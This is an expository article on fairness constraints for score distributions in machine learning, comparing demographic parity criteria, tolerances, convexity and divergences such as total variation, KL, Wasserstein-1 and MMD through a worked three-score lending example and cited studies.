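# Fairness constraints on score distributions: total variation, KL divergence and integral probability metrics

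## Background: comparing the scores of two groups

Algorithmic fairness is a field of machine learning and statistics that studies whether automated decisions treat people fairly and how to build systems that make fair decisions. Group fairness, one of its main approaches, compares outcomes across groups, such as women and men or older and younger applicants. Many decision systems first give each person a score, such as a probability of repaying a loan or finishing a degree. A fairness rule can require these scores to have similar distributions across groups. Setting the allowed difference requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The choice of measure affects what the rule means for the people it covers and how hard it is to find the best policy that obeys it.

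### A lender and two groups

For example, a lender might give each applicant a score, the predicted probability that the applicant will repay. The lender's policy is the rule that maps what is known about an applicant to a score or a decision. It may be randomised, in which case it assigns a probability to each decision and the lender draws one. The applicants fall into two sensitive groups, group 0 and group 1, each made up of people who share a protected attribute such as sex, race or age band.

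Suppose the lender uses only three scores, and that they occur with these probabilities:

| Score | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Each column is the score distribution of one group. 50% of group 0 gets the top score, compared with 30% of group 1. The average score is 0.59 in group 0 and 0.47 in group 1.

The columns don't show the group share, which is the fraction of all applicants who belong to a group. The joint distribution of score and group combines the columns with the group shares, so it can change even when the columns stay the same. In group 1, 40% of applicants score 0.2. If the two groups are equally large, applicants who belong to group 1 and score 0.2 are 20% of all applicants (0.5 × 0.4). If group 1 makes up only 10% of all applicants, they are 4% (0.1 × 0.4).

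### Parity at one threshold, and at all of them

Most lenders approve everyone who scores at or above a threshold. Demographic parity, which many authors call statistical parity, requires the decision to be statistically independent of group. For a loan, this means equal approval rates. The lender above violates parity at thresholds of both 0.5, where it approves 80% of group 0 and 60% of group 1, and 0.8, where the rates are 50% and 30%.

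Suppose the lender raises half of group 1's lowest scorers from 0.2 to 0.5. The probabilities in group 1 become 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. At a threshold of 0.5 the lender approves 80% of each group, so demographic parity holds exactly. At a threshold of 0.8 it still approves 30% of group 1 and 50% of the other group. A lender that passes an audit at 0.5 and then raises the threshold to 0.8 will therefore fail the same audit, even if no scores change.

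Thresholds change in practice. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of college admissions, where the numbers of places and applicants vary from year to year. The paper also shows that equal average scores don't guarantee equal approval rates. In its example, four people in one group score 0.4 and a fifth scores 0.9, while all six people in the other group score 0.5. Both averages are 0.5, but at a threshold of 0.5 the approval rate is 20% in the first group and 100% in the second.

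The stricter criterion asks for independence between group and the whole score. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, named it strong demographic parity. It holds when the group score distributions are identical, or equivalently when

$$\Pr(\text{score} > \tau \mid \text{group } 0) = \Pr(\text{score} > \tau \mid \text{group } 1) \quad \text{for every threshold } \tau .$$

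Their experiments show that reducing the disparity between groups at one threshold can increase the average disparity across thresholds. One dataset records whether 41,188 bank customers took up a term deposit, and the researchers split the customers into five age groups. They trained an ordinary logistic regression, then shifted each group's scores by a constant chosen to equalise the groups at a threshold of 0.5. The disparity at that threshold, summed over the five groups, fell from 0.135 to 0.018, but the average over a hundred thresholds between 0 and 1 rose from 0.134 to 0.367. Across the study's four datasets, the averaged disparity rose on two and fell on the other two.

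Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, object that making the groups' whole score distributions match constrains scores in ranges where nobody has a fairness concern, and often greatly reduces accuracy. They point out that lending audits usually look at approval and denial rates at the cutoffs in use, and that pay-transparency rules focus on medians and quartiles. They would equalise the groups at a few chosen points and leave the rest of the distribution unconstrained. If a lender applies one fixed cutoff and then discards the score, parity at that cutoff covers every decision. But if the score also sets the interest rate, or if the cutoff changes with the lender's funding, gaps elsewhere in the distribution also affect applicants.

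### Why a tolerance

Requiring exact equality usually makes predictions less accurate. Suppose the lender's scores are accurate in both groups, so that 59% of group 0 and 47% of group 1 would repay. A perfect yes-or-no predictor would mark those fractions as repayers and so would violate parity. A rule that marks the same fraction *p* of both groups as repayers must be wrong about at least |0.59 − *p*| of group 0 and at least |0.47 − *p*| of group 1. For any *p*, these two error rates add up to at least 0.12.

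*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves in general that, under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates sum to at least the difference between their base rates (here, the fractions who repay). If the marked fractions may differ by up to ε, the lower bound becomes 0.12 − ε. The bound matters most when prediction is accurate. With only three scores available, a lender who approves everyone at 0.5 or above already errs on 29% of each group, far more than the bound requires.

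A broader reason to expect a fairness constraint to worsen performance is that it removes options, so the best remaining policy can be no better than the best policy overall. *Metrizing Fairness* (Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn, 2022) makes this argument, then gives an example where it misleads because the recorded outcomes are wrong for one group. The example has two groups of equal size, and half of each group has a certain feature. In both groups, the true chance of success is 0.7 for people with the feature and 0.3 for people without it. The records are accurate for the first group, but for the second they show a success rate of 0.4 with or without the feature. The most accurate rule for the recorded outcomes rejects everyone in the second group. Its error rate is 35% on the recorded outcomes and 40% on the true ones. The best rule under exact parity accepts everyone with the feature, and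 its error rate is 40% on the recorded outcomes and 30% on the true ones. Parity improves the real decisions here because the two groups have the same true success rate, which the records don't show. Someone must know this from outside the data, since the fair rule looks worse on the records alone.

Researchers also disagree about how much a fairness constraint usually reduces performance. Chen, Tan and colleagues (*Testing Fairness with Utility Trade-offs*, 2025) cite work that found the reduction negligible in practice, and note that such studies often concern other criteria, such as equalised odds, which compares error rates between groups instead of the scores themselves.

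So the usual approach is to ask for approximate equality. A divergence is a number that is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Write *P*₀ and *P*₁ for the group score distributions that a policy π produces, *D* for the divergence and ε for the tolerance, the largest value allowed. The general problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[\text{utility of } \pi] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(P_1, P_0) \le \varepsilon .$$

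Utility is what the decision-maker wants to maximize, such as profit from repaid loans or accuracy. At ε = 0, the constraint requires strong demographic parity for any divergence *D*. As ε grows, the constraint loosens until it allows the policy the decision-maker would choose without it. Between these extremes, the choice of *D* matters because different divergences allow different policies.

Recent papers apply this template with different measures. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, minimise expected loss while bounding the distance that scores must move, rank by rank, to turn one group's distribution into another's. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) bounds the mutual information between output and group, which measures how much the output reveals about group membership, and finds that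 relaxing perfect parity raises the attainable utility. Regulators also use tolerances. The 80% rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sets one on the ratio of selection rates, under which each group's rate must be at least four fifths of the highest group's.

A policy can satisfy the constraint with or without using an applicant's group, but the choice affects its utility. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), a catalogue of fairness definitions, notes that the best rule under demographic parity generally uses group membership both to estimate each person's probability and to set the threshold.

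### Where the constraint came from

The idea of bounding a distance between outcome distributions goes back to *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011). Its main proposal is that a randomised classifier, which gives each person a distribution over outcomes, should give similar distributions to individuals who are similar for the task at hand. The paper compares distributions using either total variation or a relative metric. Total variation is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions assign to any set of outcomes. The relative metric is the largest log ratio between the probabilities they assign to any single outcome. With either measure, minimising expected loss under the constraint is a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently.

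The same paper defines a group version, statistical parity "up to bias ε", which requires the total variation between the two groups' outcome distributions to be at most ε. This means that for any set of outcomes, the two groups' probabilities of having an outcome in that set differ by at most ε.

Dwork and her co-authors did not think parity was sufficient. A firm can interview the right number of minority candidates but deliberately choose weak ones, to build a case against hiring from that group later. They also gave an example in which parity conflicts with utility. Almost all members of a 10% minority have low credit scores, most other people have high ones, and a vendor wants to show a better loan offer to high scorers. Parity requires the minority to see the better offer about as often as everyone else. If people with similar credit must also be treated similarly, low scorers in the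 majority have to see it just as often, and the vendor ends up treating all applicants alike regardless of credit. Without parity, though, a hostile vendor could replace the lesser offer with an insulting one and drive away nearly the whole minority while keeping most of its other customers. Dwork and her co-authors therefore kept parity and relaxed the requirement that similar people in different groups be treated similarly.

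### Why convexity matters

Whether anyone can solve the general problem reliably depends on its shape. A functional assigns a number to a whole distribution, as the average does. It is convex if its value at a mixture never exceeds the same mixture of its values:

$$F(\lambda P + (1-\lambda) Q) \le \lambda F(P) + (1-\lambda) F(Q), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1 .$$

If a disparity measure *F* equals 0.1 at one distribution and 0.3 at another, it is at most 0.2 at an even mixture of the two. So a mixture of two distributions within the tolerance is also within the tolerance.

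If the disparity is convex in the policy and expected utility is linear in it, every local optimum under a limit on disparity is also a global optimum. Utility is linear in this sense when a lender mixes two policies by tossing a weighted coin for each applicant to decide which one to apply. Suppose policy A respects the limit, and so does a better policy B that is far from A. If the lender applies B with probability 1/100 and A otherwise, the mixture still respects the limit, by convexity, and its utility exceeds A's by a hundredth of the difference between B's and A's. A small step from A therefore improves utility, so A is not a local optimum.

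Mixing policies also shows that extra tolerance brings diminishing returns. An even mixture of the best policy at ε = 0 and the best policy at ε = 0.2 satisfies a limit of 0.1, and its utility is the average of theirs. The best policy at ε = 0.1 has at least that much utility, so raising the tolerance from 0 to 0.1 adds at least as much utility as raising it from 0.1 to 0.2.

The dual problem measures this trade-off between utility and disparity. It replaces the hard limit ε with a penalty for each unit of disparity, and the designer looks for the penalty at which the best policy just meets the limit. If the problem is convex and ε is above zero, the dual has the same optimal value as the original, because at least one policy, giving everyone the same score, has disparity strictly below the limit. The penalty per unit is then the rate at which the optimal utility rises with ε. Standard solvers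 use this structure, and the gap between the original and dual values they compute bounds how far a candidate policy can be from the best.

These guarantees no longer hold without convexity. Rychener and colleagues note that training problems with hard fairness constraints are often non-convex and unsuitable for gradient descent, and that practitioners therefore usually relax the constraints.

It is therefore useful to know which divergences give convex constraints. Chen and colleagues list three kinds of fairness limit as examples of convex functionals: total variation; KL divergence, which averages the log ratio of two distributions; and integral probability metrics, which take the largest difference in average value over a chosen set of functions. Their examples vary the distribution of people's features and hold the policy fixed. That suits an auditor, who has one policy and is unsure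 about the population. A lender looking for a policy holds the population fixed and varies the scores, and a constraint that is convex in the feature distribution need not be convex in the scores.

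## Deciding which distributions should match

The constraint *D*(*P*₁, *P*₀) ≤ ε can apply to any pair of distributions, so the first step is to choose which two to compare. A lender could compare the groups' scores, its decisions about them, or what happens to applicants afterwards. For each of these, it could include everyone in both groups or only people who are alike in some respect, such as those who would repay. A policy that satisfies the constraint exactly for one pair of distributions can violate it by a wide margin for another.

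### One definition, several criteria

Rychener and colleagues express both choices in a single definition. A scoring function *S* takes a person's prediction and actual outcome and returns the quantity to compare, which may be the prediction itself or the size of its error. A family of conditioning sets *C*₁, *C*₂, … fixes which people to compare. The policy is fair at level ε if

$$\big|\Pr(S \le \tau \mid \text{group } 0, C_j) - \Pr(S \le \tau \mid \text{group } 1, C_j)\big| \le \varepsilon$$

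for every threshold τ and every conditioning set *C*ⱼ. The largest gap over all thresholds is the Kolmogorov distance between the two distributions of *S*. Other divergences can take its place.

The lender with three scores shows how much the choice matters. Its scores are accurate in both groups. Of every 100 people in group 0, 59 repay: 4 of the 20 who score 0.2, 15 of the 30 who score 0.5 and 40 of the 50 who score 0.8. So 68% of group 0's repayers have the top score. The same calculation for group 1 gives 51%. Repeating it for each criterion gives these gaps:

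| Criterion | Quantity compared | People compared | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Score | Everyone | 0.20 |
| Equal opportunity | Score | Those who repay | 0.17 |
| Equalised odds | Score | Those who repay and, separately, those who default | 0.21 |
| Risk parity | Prediction error | Everyone | 0 |

Statistical parity in this table applies to the whole score distribution, so at ε = 0 it is strong demographic parity. For risk parity, the error is the distance between the score and the outcome (1 for repayment, 0 for default). Someone who scores 0.2 and defaults has an error of 0.2, and so does someone who scores 0.8 and repays. In both groups, 56% of people have an error of 0.2, 30% have 0.5 and 14% have 0.8. The lender's predictions are equally accurate for both groups, although group 1 gets lower scores.

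Equal opportunity and equalised odds allow for different repayment rates, so they appeal to a lender who thinks those differences are real. But checking them requires the true outcome, and a lender learns whether someone repays only after making the loan. Conditional statistical parity compares people from different groups who share certain features, such as income, and its result depends heavily on which features are chosen. If the lender conditions on all the features it uses, any rule that does not use group membership passes, even one that rejects nearly everyone in group 1.

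Conditioning on the true outcome can also make a criterion reduce accuracy far more, as *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) shows with an example about noisy data. Suppose two groups are equally large, half of each would repay a loan, and the lender sees only a credit report marked good or bad. The mark is correct for everyone in group 0 but for only 80% of group 1. A lender who approves everyone with a good report makes the wrong decision for 10% of applicants. This policy also approves half of each group, so requiring demographic parity adds no errors.

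Equalised odds requires the lender to approve defaulters in both groups at the same rate. Defaulters in group 0 always have bad reports, but a fifth of those in group 1 have good ones, so a lender that can't see group must approve good and bad reports equally often. It then ignores the reports, and its error rate is 50%. A tolerance of 0.1 would reduce that to 30%. A lender that can see group can instead get an error rate of 20% by reversing a fifth of group 0's reports, which makes them as unreliable as group 1's.

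### Decisions and their outcomes

If two groups have the same score distribution, any decisions that depend only on the score will be made at the same rates in both groups. Their outcomes after the decision can still differ, because the same decision can affect the groups differently.

Suppose a job-training programme has places for half its applicants, who come in equal numbers from two groups. Without training, 40% of each group find work. With training, 70% of group 0 do, but only 50% of group 1, perhaps because more of them drop out to care for relatives. If the programme admits half of each group, 55% of group 0 and 45% of group 1 find work. To equalise employment and still fill every place, it must admit 25% of group 0 and 75% of group 1, and then 47.5% of each group find work. In the terms of *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), equal admission rates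 are action fairness and equal employment rates are outcome fairness.

Outcome fairness is harder to check because we observe each person's outcome only under the treatment they received. The standard approach defines a potential outcome for each person under each treatment. Kock and Preinerstorfer (2024), in *Regularizing Fairness in Optimal Policy Learning with Distributional Targets*, use this approach to estimate the whole distribution of outcomes that a policy would produce in each group. They assume unconfoundedness: among people with the same features and group, the treatment a person received in the data is independent of that person's potential outcomes. Random assignment guarantees this, but the assumption would fail if a programme had admitted its most motivated applicants and the data didn't record motivation. They also assume that each treatment had some chance of being used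 for every combination of features and group.

Under these assumptions, the outcome distribution in group *z* is

$$F_z(y) = \sum_x \Pr(x \mid z) \sum_i \pi_i(x)\, F^i(y \mid x, z).$$

Here π*ᵢ*(*x*) is the probability that the policy gives treatment *i* to someone with features *x*, and *Fⁱ*(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the fraction of such people in group *z* whose outcome under that treatment would be at most *y*. The policy can't use group, but the estimates do. Kock and Preinerstorfer then look for the policy that maximises

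$$(1-\lambda)\, T(F) - \lambda \max_z S(F_z, F).$$

*F* is the outcome distribution in the whole population, and *T* measures how good it is, for example by its mean, its median or a welfare measure that falls with inequality. *S* measures how far each group's distribution is from the population's, rather than from the other group's, for example by the Kolmogorov distance. The weight λ sets how much fairness counts. A decision-maker without a fixed λ can solve the problem for a range of values to see the trade-off.

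Kock and Preinerstorfer use a penalty partly because a hard limit may be impossible to meet. A lender can always reach zero disparity in scores by giving everyone the same score, but treating everyone alike may not equalise outcomes. For example, if the programme had room to train everybody, the employment gap would be 20 points. Working with outcomes also requires data that cover every combination of features, group and treatment. The bound they prove on the expected shortfall from the best policy shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times the data, and it is larger when a group is small or a treatment was rare.

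Bian and colleagues aim for both kinds of fairness at once. Their main version requires that people with the same features in different groups have the same probability of each decision and the same average outcome. They call this equal opportunity, although it conditions on features rather than the true outcome and compares only averages. Another version compares each person with a counterfactual self. In their example, an applicant, Nancy, has a test score of 59 but would have scored 50 as a man, and fairness requires the same chance of admission in both cases.

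Often no policy is fair in both senses. Among people with given features, let *d*₁ be the difference between the groups' average outcomes with treatment and *d*₀ the difference without it. If the policy treats both groups with probability *p*, the difference in outcomes is *p d*₁ + (1 − *p*) *d*₀. This can be zero only if *d*₁ and *d*₀ have opposite signs or one of them is zero. In the training example, the groups do equally well without training and differ with it, so the only policy that is fair in both senses trains nobody.

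When no such policy exists, Bian and colleagues collect the policies for which no alternative improves one kind of fairness without worsening the other, then choose the one with the highest value to the decision-maker. They tested the method on two datasets, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The first covers 18,276 Belgian motor-insurance customers, whom the policy labels high-risk or low-risk. The data lack premiums, so the researchers simulated them. The second covers 335 applicants to an entrepreneurship programme, and the outcome is whether they worked in a start-up straight afterwards. The researchers capped admissions at 179, the number admitted in the data, because the best policy without a cap was to admit everyone. The table gives their estimates for the version that compares people with the same features. The gaps are mean squared differences between the groups.

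| Policy | Insurance: value | Action gap | Outcome gap | Training: value | Action gap | Outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value | −9.38 | 0.33 | 1.14 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Action fairness only | −10.22 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Outcome fairness only | −10.34 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Both | −10.16 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

For a rule that doesn't randomise, the action gap is the share of people whose decision would change if only their gender changed. In the training data it falls from 68% to 9%, while the share working in start-ups falls by only one point. The outcome gap shrinks less. Its square root, which puts it in ordinary units, falls from about 35 percentage points to about 24. These figures depend on a fitted model of what would have happened to each applicant, and only about 89 of the 335 applicants were women.

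A loan that ends in default damages the borrower's credit record, so equal approval rates today can leave a group less creditworthy next year. Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, therefore compare the total improvement in qualifications that members of each group can expect over a series of decisions. This comparison requires a model of how people's qualifications respond to each decision, which a score audit does not need.

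### When equal distributions are a good aim

Rychener and colleagues prove that if the chance of success, given a person's features, has the same distribution in both groups, then at least one of the most accurate rules satisfies statistical parity, so parity need not reduce accuracy.

The true outcomes in their biased-label example meet this condition, but the second group's records don't show that a feature predicts success. Parity changes the unconstrained rule's decision only for the quarter of people who are in the second group and have that feature, from rejection to acceptance. According to the records, only 40% of them succeed, so accepting them raises their error rate from 40% to 60% and the overall error rate by 5 percentage points. In truth 70% succeed, so accepting them lowers their error rate from 70% to 30% and the overall error rate by 10 percentage points.

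The example also requires that one rule apply to both groups. Parity fixes how many people in the second group the rule accepts, but not which ones. In that group's records, the success rate is the same with and without the feature, so a rule that can use group does equally well on the records whether it accepts the half with the feature or the half without it. If it accepts the half without it, its true error is 0.50, compared with 0.40 under no constraint. Applying one rule to both groups removes the tie because success depends on the feature in the first group's records.

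A second example from Rychener and colleagues shows the opposite. An employer sets salaries by predicting candidates' skill, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 both for those aged 40 or under and for those over 40. A younger candidate's skill equals their college grade. An older candidate's skill equals their work experience, which the employer doesn't observe and which is unrelated to their grade. The best prediction is therefore the grade for a younger candidate and the average, 0.5, for an older one. The two distributions of predictions have the same mean, but the younger group's is spread uniformly between 0 and 1, while the older group's is concentrated at 0.5.

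If the age groups are equally large, the best predictor under exact parity gives each candidate the average of their grade and 0.5. An older candidate with a grade of 0.9 gets 0.7, and one with a grade of 0.1 gets 0.3, though older candidates with these grades are equally skilled on average. Their pay is in effect random, since randomly assigned predictions with the same spread would be just as accurate for them. Predictions for younger candidates also become less accurate, because the formula pulls them towards 0.5. The overall mean squared error rises from 0.042 to 0.063.

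It is hard to see who gains from this. Both groups are equally skilled, which is the condition people usually have in mind when they argue for parity. The groups differ in how much the employer can predict about them. The sensible remedy is to find out about older candidates' work experience, and constraining the score distributions only hides the need for this information.

### When base rates differ

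*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, by Zhao and Gordon, shows that when two groups succeed at different rates, their error rates under parity sum to at least that difference. This lower bound holds for any algorithm, including one that uses group membership, but it assumes that the recorded outcome is the right target. In the biased-label example, the recorded success rates are 50% and 40%, so the bound on recorded errors is 0.1, but the true rates are equal, so the bound on true errors is zero. The bound also weights both groups' error rates equally, regardless of group size, so a predictor can have a low overall error rate and still put nearly all the required error on a small minority.

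Parity can reduce accuracy even when base rates are equal. In another of Rychener and colleagues' examples, half of each group succeeds, but the same feature predicts success differently in each group, so the most accurate rule accepts 20% of one and 80% of the other. Its error rates sum to 0.76, compared with 0.82 for the best randomised rule that satisfies parity, even though the bound is zero.

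Zhao and Gordon also measured the trade-off on US census data from 1994, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000. They trained a neural network to predict who did, with a penalty that grew when a second network could infer gender from its internal features. Without the penalty, the gap between the fractions of men and women predicted to be high earners was 0.189, and the network misclassified 15.7% of people. A moderately strong penalty cut the gap to 0.032 and raised the error rate to 16.6%. A penalty ten times stronger cut the gap only to 0.028 and raised the error rate to 20.1%. Most of the gap could therefore be removed with little loss of accuracy, but reducing it slightly further added much more error. The lower bound on the sum of the error rates for men and women doesn't explain this pattern, because the bound is 0.197 for exact parity and the sum was already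 0.275 with no penalty.

### Equality by lowering the better-off group

A divergence doesn't show which group is worse off. Total variation stays the same if the groups swap distributions. An integral probability metric can be read as the largest gap in expected utility between groups, ignoring the gap's sign. KL divergence changes when the groups swap places, but its value doesn't show which group has the higher scores. A lender can therefore meet any limit on the divergence by lowering the better-off group's scores or by rejecting everyone. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down" and argues that many current fairness measures have this problem.

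A partial remedy is to use a measure that depends on which group is worse off. Kock and Preinerstorfer allow a one-sided version of the Kolmogorov distance, which counts a gap only where a larger share of a group than of the population is at or below some outcome. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population and the largest gap between its cumulative distribution and the majority's is 0.2. The one-sided measure is 0.18 if the minority is behind everywhere and 0.02 if the majority is, while the two-sided measure is 0.18 in both cases. But making the better-off group worse off still reduces the one-sided measure, even if the disadvantaged group gains nothing.

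The usual reply, that the policy must also maximise utility, rules out rejecting everyone, because a lender who does so earns nothing. Whether it rules out milder cases depends on whose utility counts. Suppose the lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 2 on a default. It profits only from applicants who score 0.8, so it approves 50% of group 0 and 30% of group 1. To reach parity, it can reject another fifth of group 0, giving up an expected 0.4 per person, or approve another fifth of group 1, who score 0.5, and lose an expected 0.5 per person. If the groups are equally large, rejecting costs less, so the most profitable policy under parity denies loans to another fifth of group 0 and approves no additional applicants from group 1.

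Counting the applicants' interests changes the best policy. If each approval is worth just 0.1 to the applicant and the utility term includes this, each rejection lowers utility by 0.5 and each extra approval by 0.4, so it is best to approve half of each group. Group size can also change the result. If group 1 were only a tenth of all applicants, even a lender who cares only about profit would lose less by making the extra approvals than by making the rejections.

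The order in which a method considers fairness and utility can have the same effect. Bian and colleagues choose the highest-value policy from those that pass the fairness comparison. In the training example, only the policy that trains nobody passes, because it has no gap of either kind, so their method would leave everyone with a 40% chance of work. Viviano and Bradic, in *Fair Policy Targeting* (2020), reverse the order. They start from the policies under which no group can gain unless another loses, and choose the least unfair of those. If unfairness means the gap in employment, their method chooses the policy that fills every place and gets 47.5% of each group into work. Compared with admitting half of each group, this lowers employment by 7.5 percentage points in group 0 and raises it by 2.5 in group 1.

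*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* proposes a firmer protection, minimum rate constraints, which set a floor that a rate such as approval or accuracy must reach in every group. If the lender must approve at least as many people in each group as it would without the parity rule, it can reach parity only by approving at least half of each group. A floor on approval rates is linear in the policy's probabilities, so adding it keeps a convex problem convex. But it helps only if approval is good for people, and half of the extra borrowers in group 1 would default. Where default does serious harm, the floor should apply to outcomes rather than approvals.

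Floors can also make exact equality impossible. In the training programme, group 1 can't get above 50% employment even if all its members are trained. If group 0 must keep the 55% employment it has when half of each group is admitted, at most half of group 1 can be admitted, so the employment gap can't fall below 10 points. Any tolerance smaller than 0.1 would then rule out every policy.

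## Choosing a divergence and a tolerance

After deciding which distributions should match, the designer still has to choose a divergence *D* and a tolerance ε for the constraint *D*(*P*₁, *P*₀) ≤ ε. The meaning of ε depends on *D*, because two groups' scores can be 0.01 apart on one measure and infinitely far apart on another. A tolerance of 0.05 may therefore be strict under one divergence and barely restrict the scores under another.

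Most measures in use belong to one of two families. F-divergences compare how probable each score is in the two groups. Integral probability metrics (IPMs) take a set of functions of the score and compare each function's average between the groups. Total variation (TV) belongs to both families.

### Comparing probabilities score by score

Total variation, the largest difference in probability over all sets of scores, equals half the summed absolute differences:

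$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_B |P(B)-Q(B)| = \tfrac12 \sum_z |P(z)-Q(z)| .$$

The two expressions agree because the set *B* that maximizes the difference in probability contains every score that is more probable under *P* than under *Q*. Both distributions sum to 1, so the excess on that set equals the shortfall everywhere else, and each is half the sum of the absolute differences. For the lender with three scores, the absolute differences are 0.2, 0 and 0.2, so the total variation is 0.20. The maximizing set contains only the score 0.2, which 40% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 receive.

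Total variation also measures how well someone could guess an applicant's group from the score. If the groups are equally large, the best guess is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, which is 60% here, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

KL divergence averages a log ratio:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_z P(z)\,\ln\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)} .$$

A score of 0.2 is twice as common in group 1 as in group 0, so seeing it doubles the odds that an applicant belongs to group 1. A score of 0.5 leaves the odds unchanged, and a score of 0.8 multiplies them by 0.6. KL(*P*₁‖*P*₀) averages the logs of these factors over the members of group 1, which gives 0.4 ln 2 + 0.3 ln 1 + 0.3 ln 0.6 = 0.124 nats. This corresponds to a geometric mean factor of about 1.13. KL(*P*₀‖*P*₁) inverts the factors and averages their logs over group 0, which gives 0.117 nats.

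Both measures are special cases of one formula. Take any convex function *f* with *f*(1) = 0, apply it to the ratio of the two probabilities, and average under the second distribution:

$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_z Q(z)\, f\!\left(\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}\right).$$

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* lists *f*(*t*) = *t* ln *t* as giving KL divergence, −ln *t* as giving KL with the groups swapped, and |*t* − 1|/2 as giving total variation. It also lists the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two groups from an even mixture of both. This divergence is 0.030 for the lender and cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.693. Total variation is the only f-divergence that is a true distance, meaning that it is symmetric and that going from *P* to *Q* through a third distribution is never shorter than going directly. That property matters when there are more than two groups.

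### Comparing averages over test functions

An integral probability metric starts from a set Ψ of test functions, called the generator. Each test function ψ assigns a number to every score. The metric is the largest difference in average value that any of them produces:

$$D_\Psi(P,Q) = \sup_{\psi\in\Psi} \big|\mathbb{E}_P[\psi] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\psi]\big| .$$

The Kolmogorov distance uses test functions that equal 1 up to some threshold and 0 above it. A group's average of such a function is the fraction of the group at or below the threshold, so the distance is the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distribution functions. For the lender, the gap is 0.20 at thresholds from 0.2 up to 0.8 and zero elsewhere.

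The Wasserstein-1 distance uses functions that change by at most one unit per unit of score (Lipschitz functions). Kantorovich and Rubinstein proved that it equals the least average distance that scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. To turn group 1's column into group 0's, the lender must move 20% of the group from 0.2 to 0.8, so the distance is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. For scores on a line, it also equals the area between the two cumulative distribution functions, which here differ by 0.20 over an interval of length 0.6.

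In this example the Wasserstein-1 distance equals the difference in average scores, because group 0 has the higher score at every rank. In other cases the distance can be larger than that difference. In the example from Han and colleagues, four people in one group score 0.4 and a fifth scores 0.9, while everyone in the other group scores 0.5. The averages are equal, but the distance is 0.16.

Total variation is an IPM whose test functions are all functions with values between 0 and 1. Many authors let them range between −1 and 1 instead, which doubles the result. On the lender's scores, the function that is 1 at 0.2, 0 at 0.5 and −1 at 0.8 averages 0.1 in group 1 and −0.3 in group 0, a difference of 0.40. Rychener and colleagues define total variation as the largest difference in probability over sets of scores, which gives 0.20, but the class of test functions they list for it gives 0.40.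 A tolerance of 0.1 with the −1 to 1 range is equivalent to 0.05 with the 0 to 1 range, so anyone copying a tolerance from a paper or a software package should first compute the measure for two groups with no scores in common, which gives 1 with the 0 to 1 range and 2 with the other.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) builds its test functions from a kernel, a function *k*(*z*, *z*′) that says how similar two scores are. The Gaussian kernel exp(−(*z* − *z*′)²/(2σ²)) is 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they separate, at a rate set by the width σ. Each test function is a weighted sum of such bumps, or a limit of such sums, and the kernel also defines a norm that grows as a function becomes taller or more jagged. MMD allows every function with norm at most 1. There is no need to search among them, since the maximum has a closed form:

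$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}\,k(Z,Z') + \mathbb{E}\,k(W,W') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(Z,W),$$

where *Z* and *Z*′ are independent draws from *P*, and *W* and *W*′ from *Q*. With σ = 0.3, scores of 0.2 and 0.8 have similarity 0.135. The squared MMD for the lender is then 0.04 + 0.04 − 2 × 0.04 × 0.135 = 0.069, so the MMD is 0.263. The test function that attains it is about 0.66 at a score of 0.2, 0 at 0.5 and −0.66 at 0.8.

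Rychener and colleagues also use the 𝓛²-distance, which squares the gap between the cumulative distribution functions, integrates the result over all thresholds and takes the square root. For the lender this gives 0.155, which is between the Wasserstein-1 distance and the Kolmogorov distance. The 𝓛²-distance is an MMD with a kernel built from the distance between scores.

### What each measure counts as a difference

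Now suppose everyone in one group scores 0.50 and everyone in the other scores 0.51. Few people would call this a serious disparity, at least before knowing how the lender uses the scores.

| Measure | Three-score lender | 0.50 against 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.20 | 1 |
| KL, group 1 from group 0 | 0.124 | infinite |
| KL, group 0 from group 1 | 0.117 | infinite |
| Kolmogorov | 0.20 | 1 |
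| Wasserstein-1 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel, σ = 0.3 | 0.263 | 0.033 |

If everyone in one group scores 0.50 and everyone in the other scores 0.51, total variation and KL divergence have the same values as they would if the scores were 0 and 1, because in both cases the groups have no score in common. The Kolmogorov distance depends on the order of the scores but not on the distance between them. Wasserstein-1 and MMD are small because 0.50 and 0.51 are close.

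Now suppose instead that two groups have identical scores, except that 2% of group 1 score 0 where their counterparts in group 0 score 0.5. The Wasserstein-1 distance is again 0.01, but total variation, which was 1 when everyone's score differed slightly, is now 0.02. Total variation is the share of people affected, and Wasserstein-1 multiplies that share by how far their scores move, so each is of little help on its own to a designer who worries about a few people suffering a large drop.

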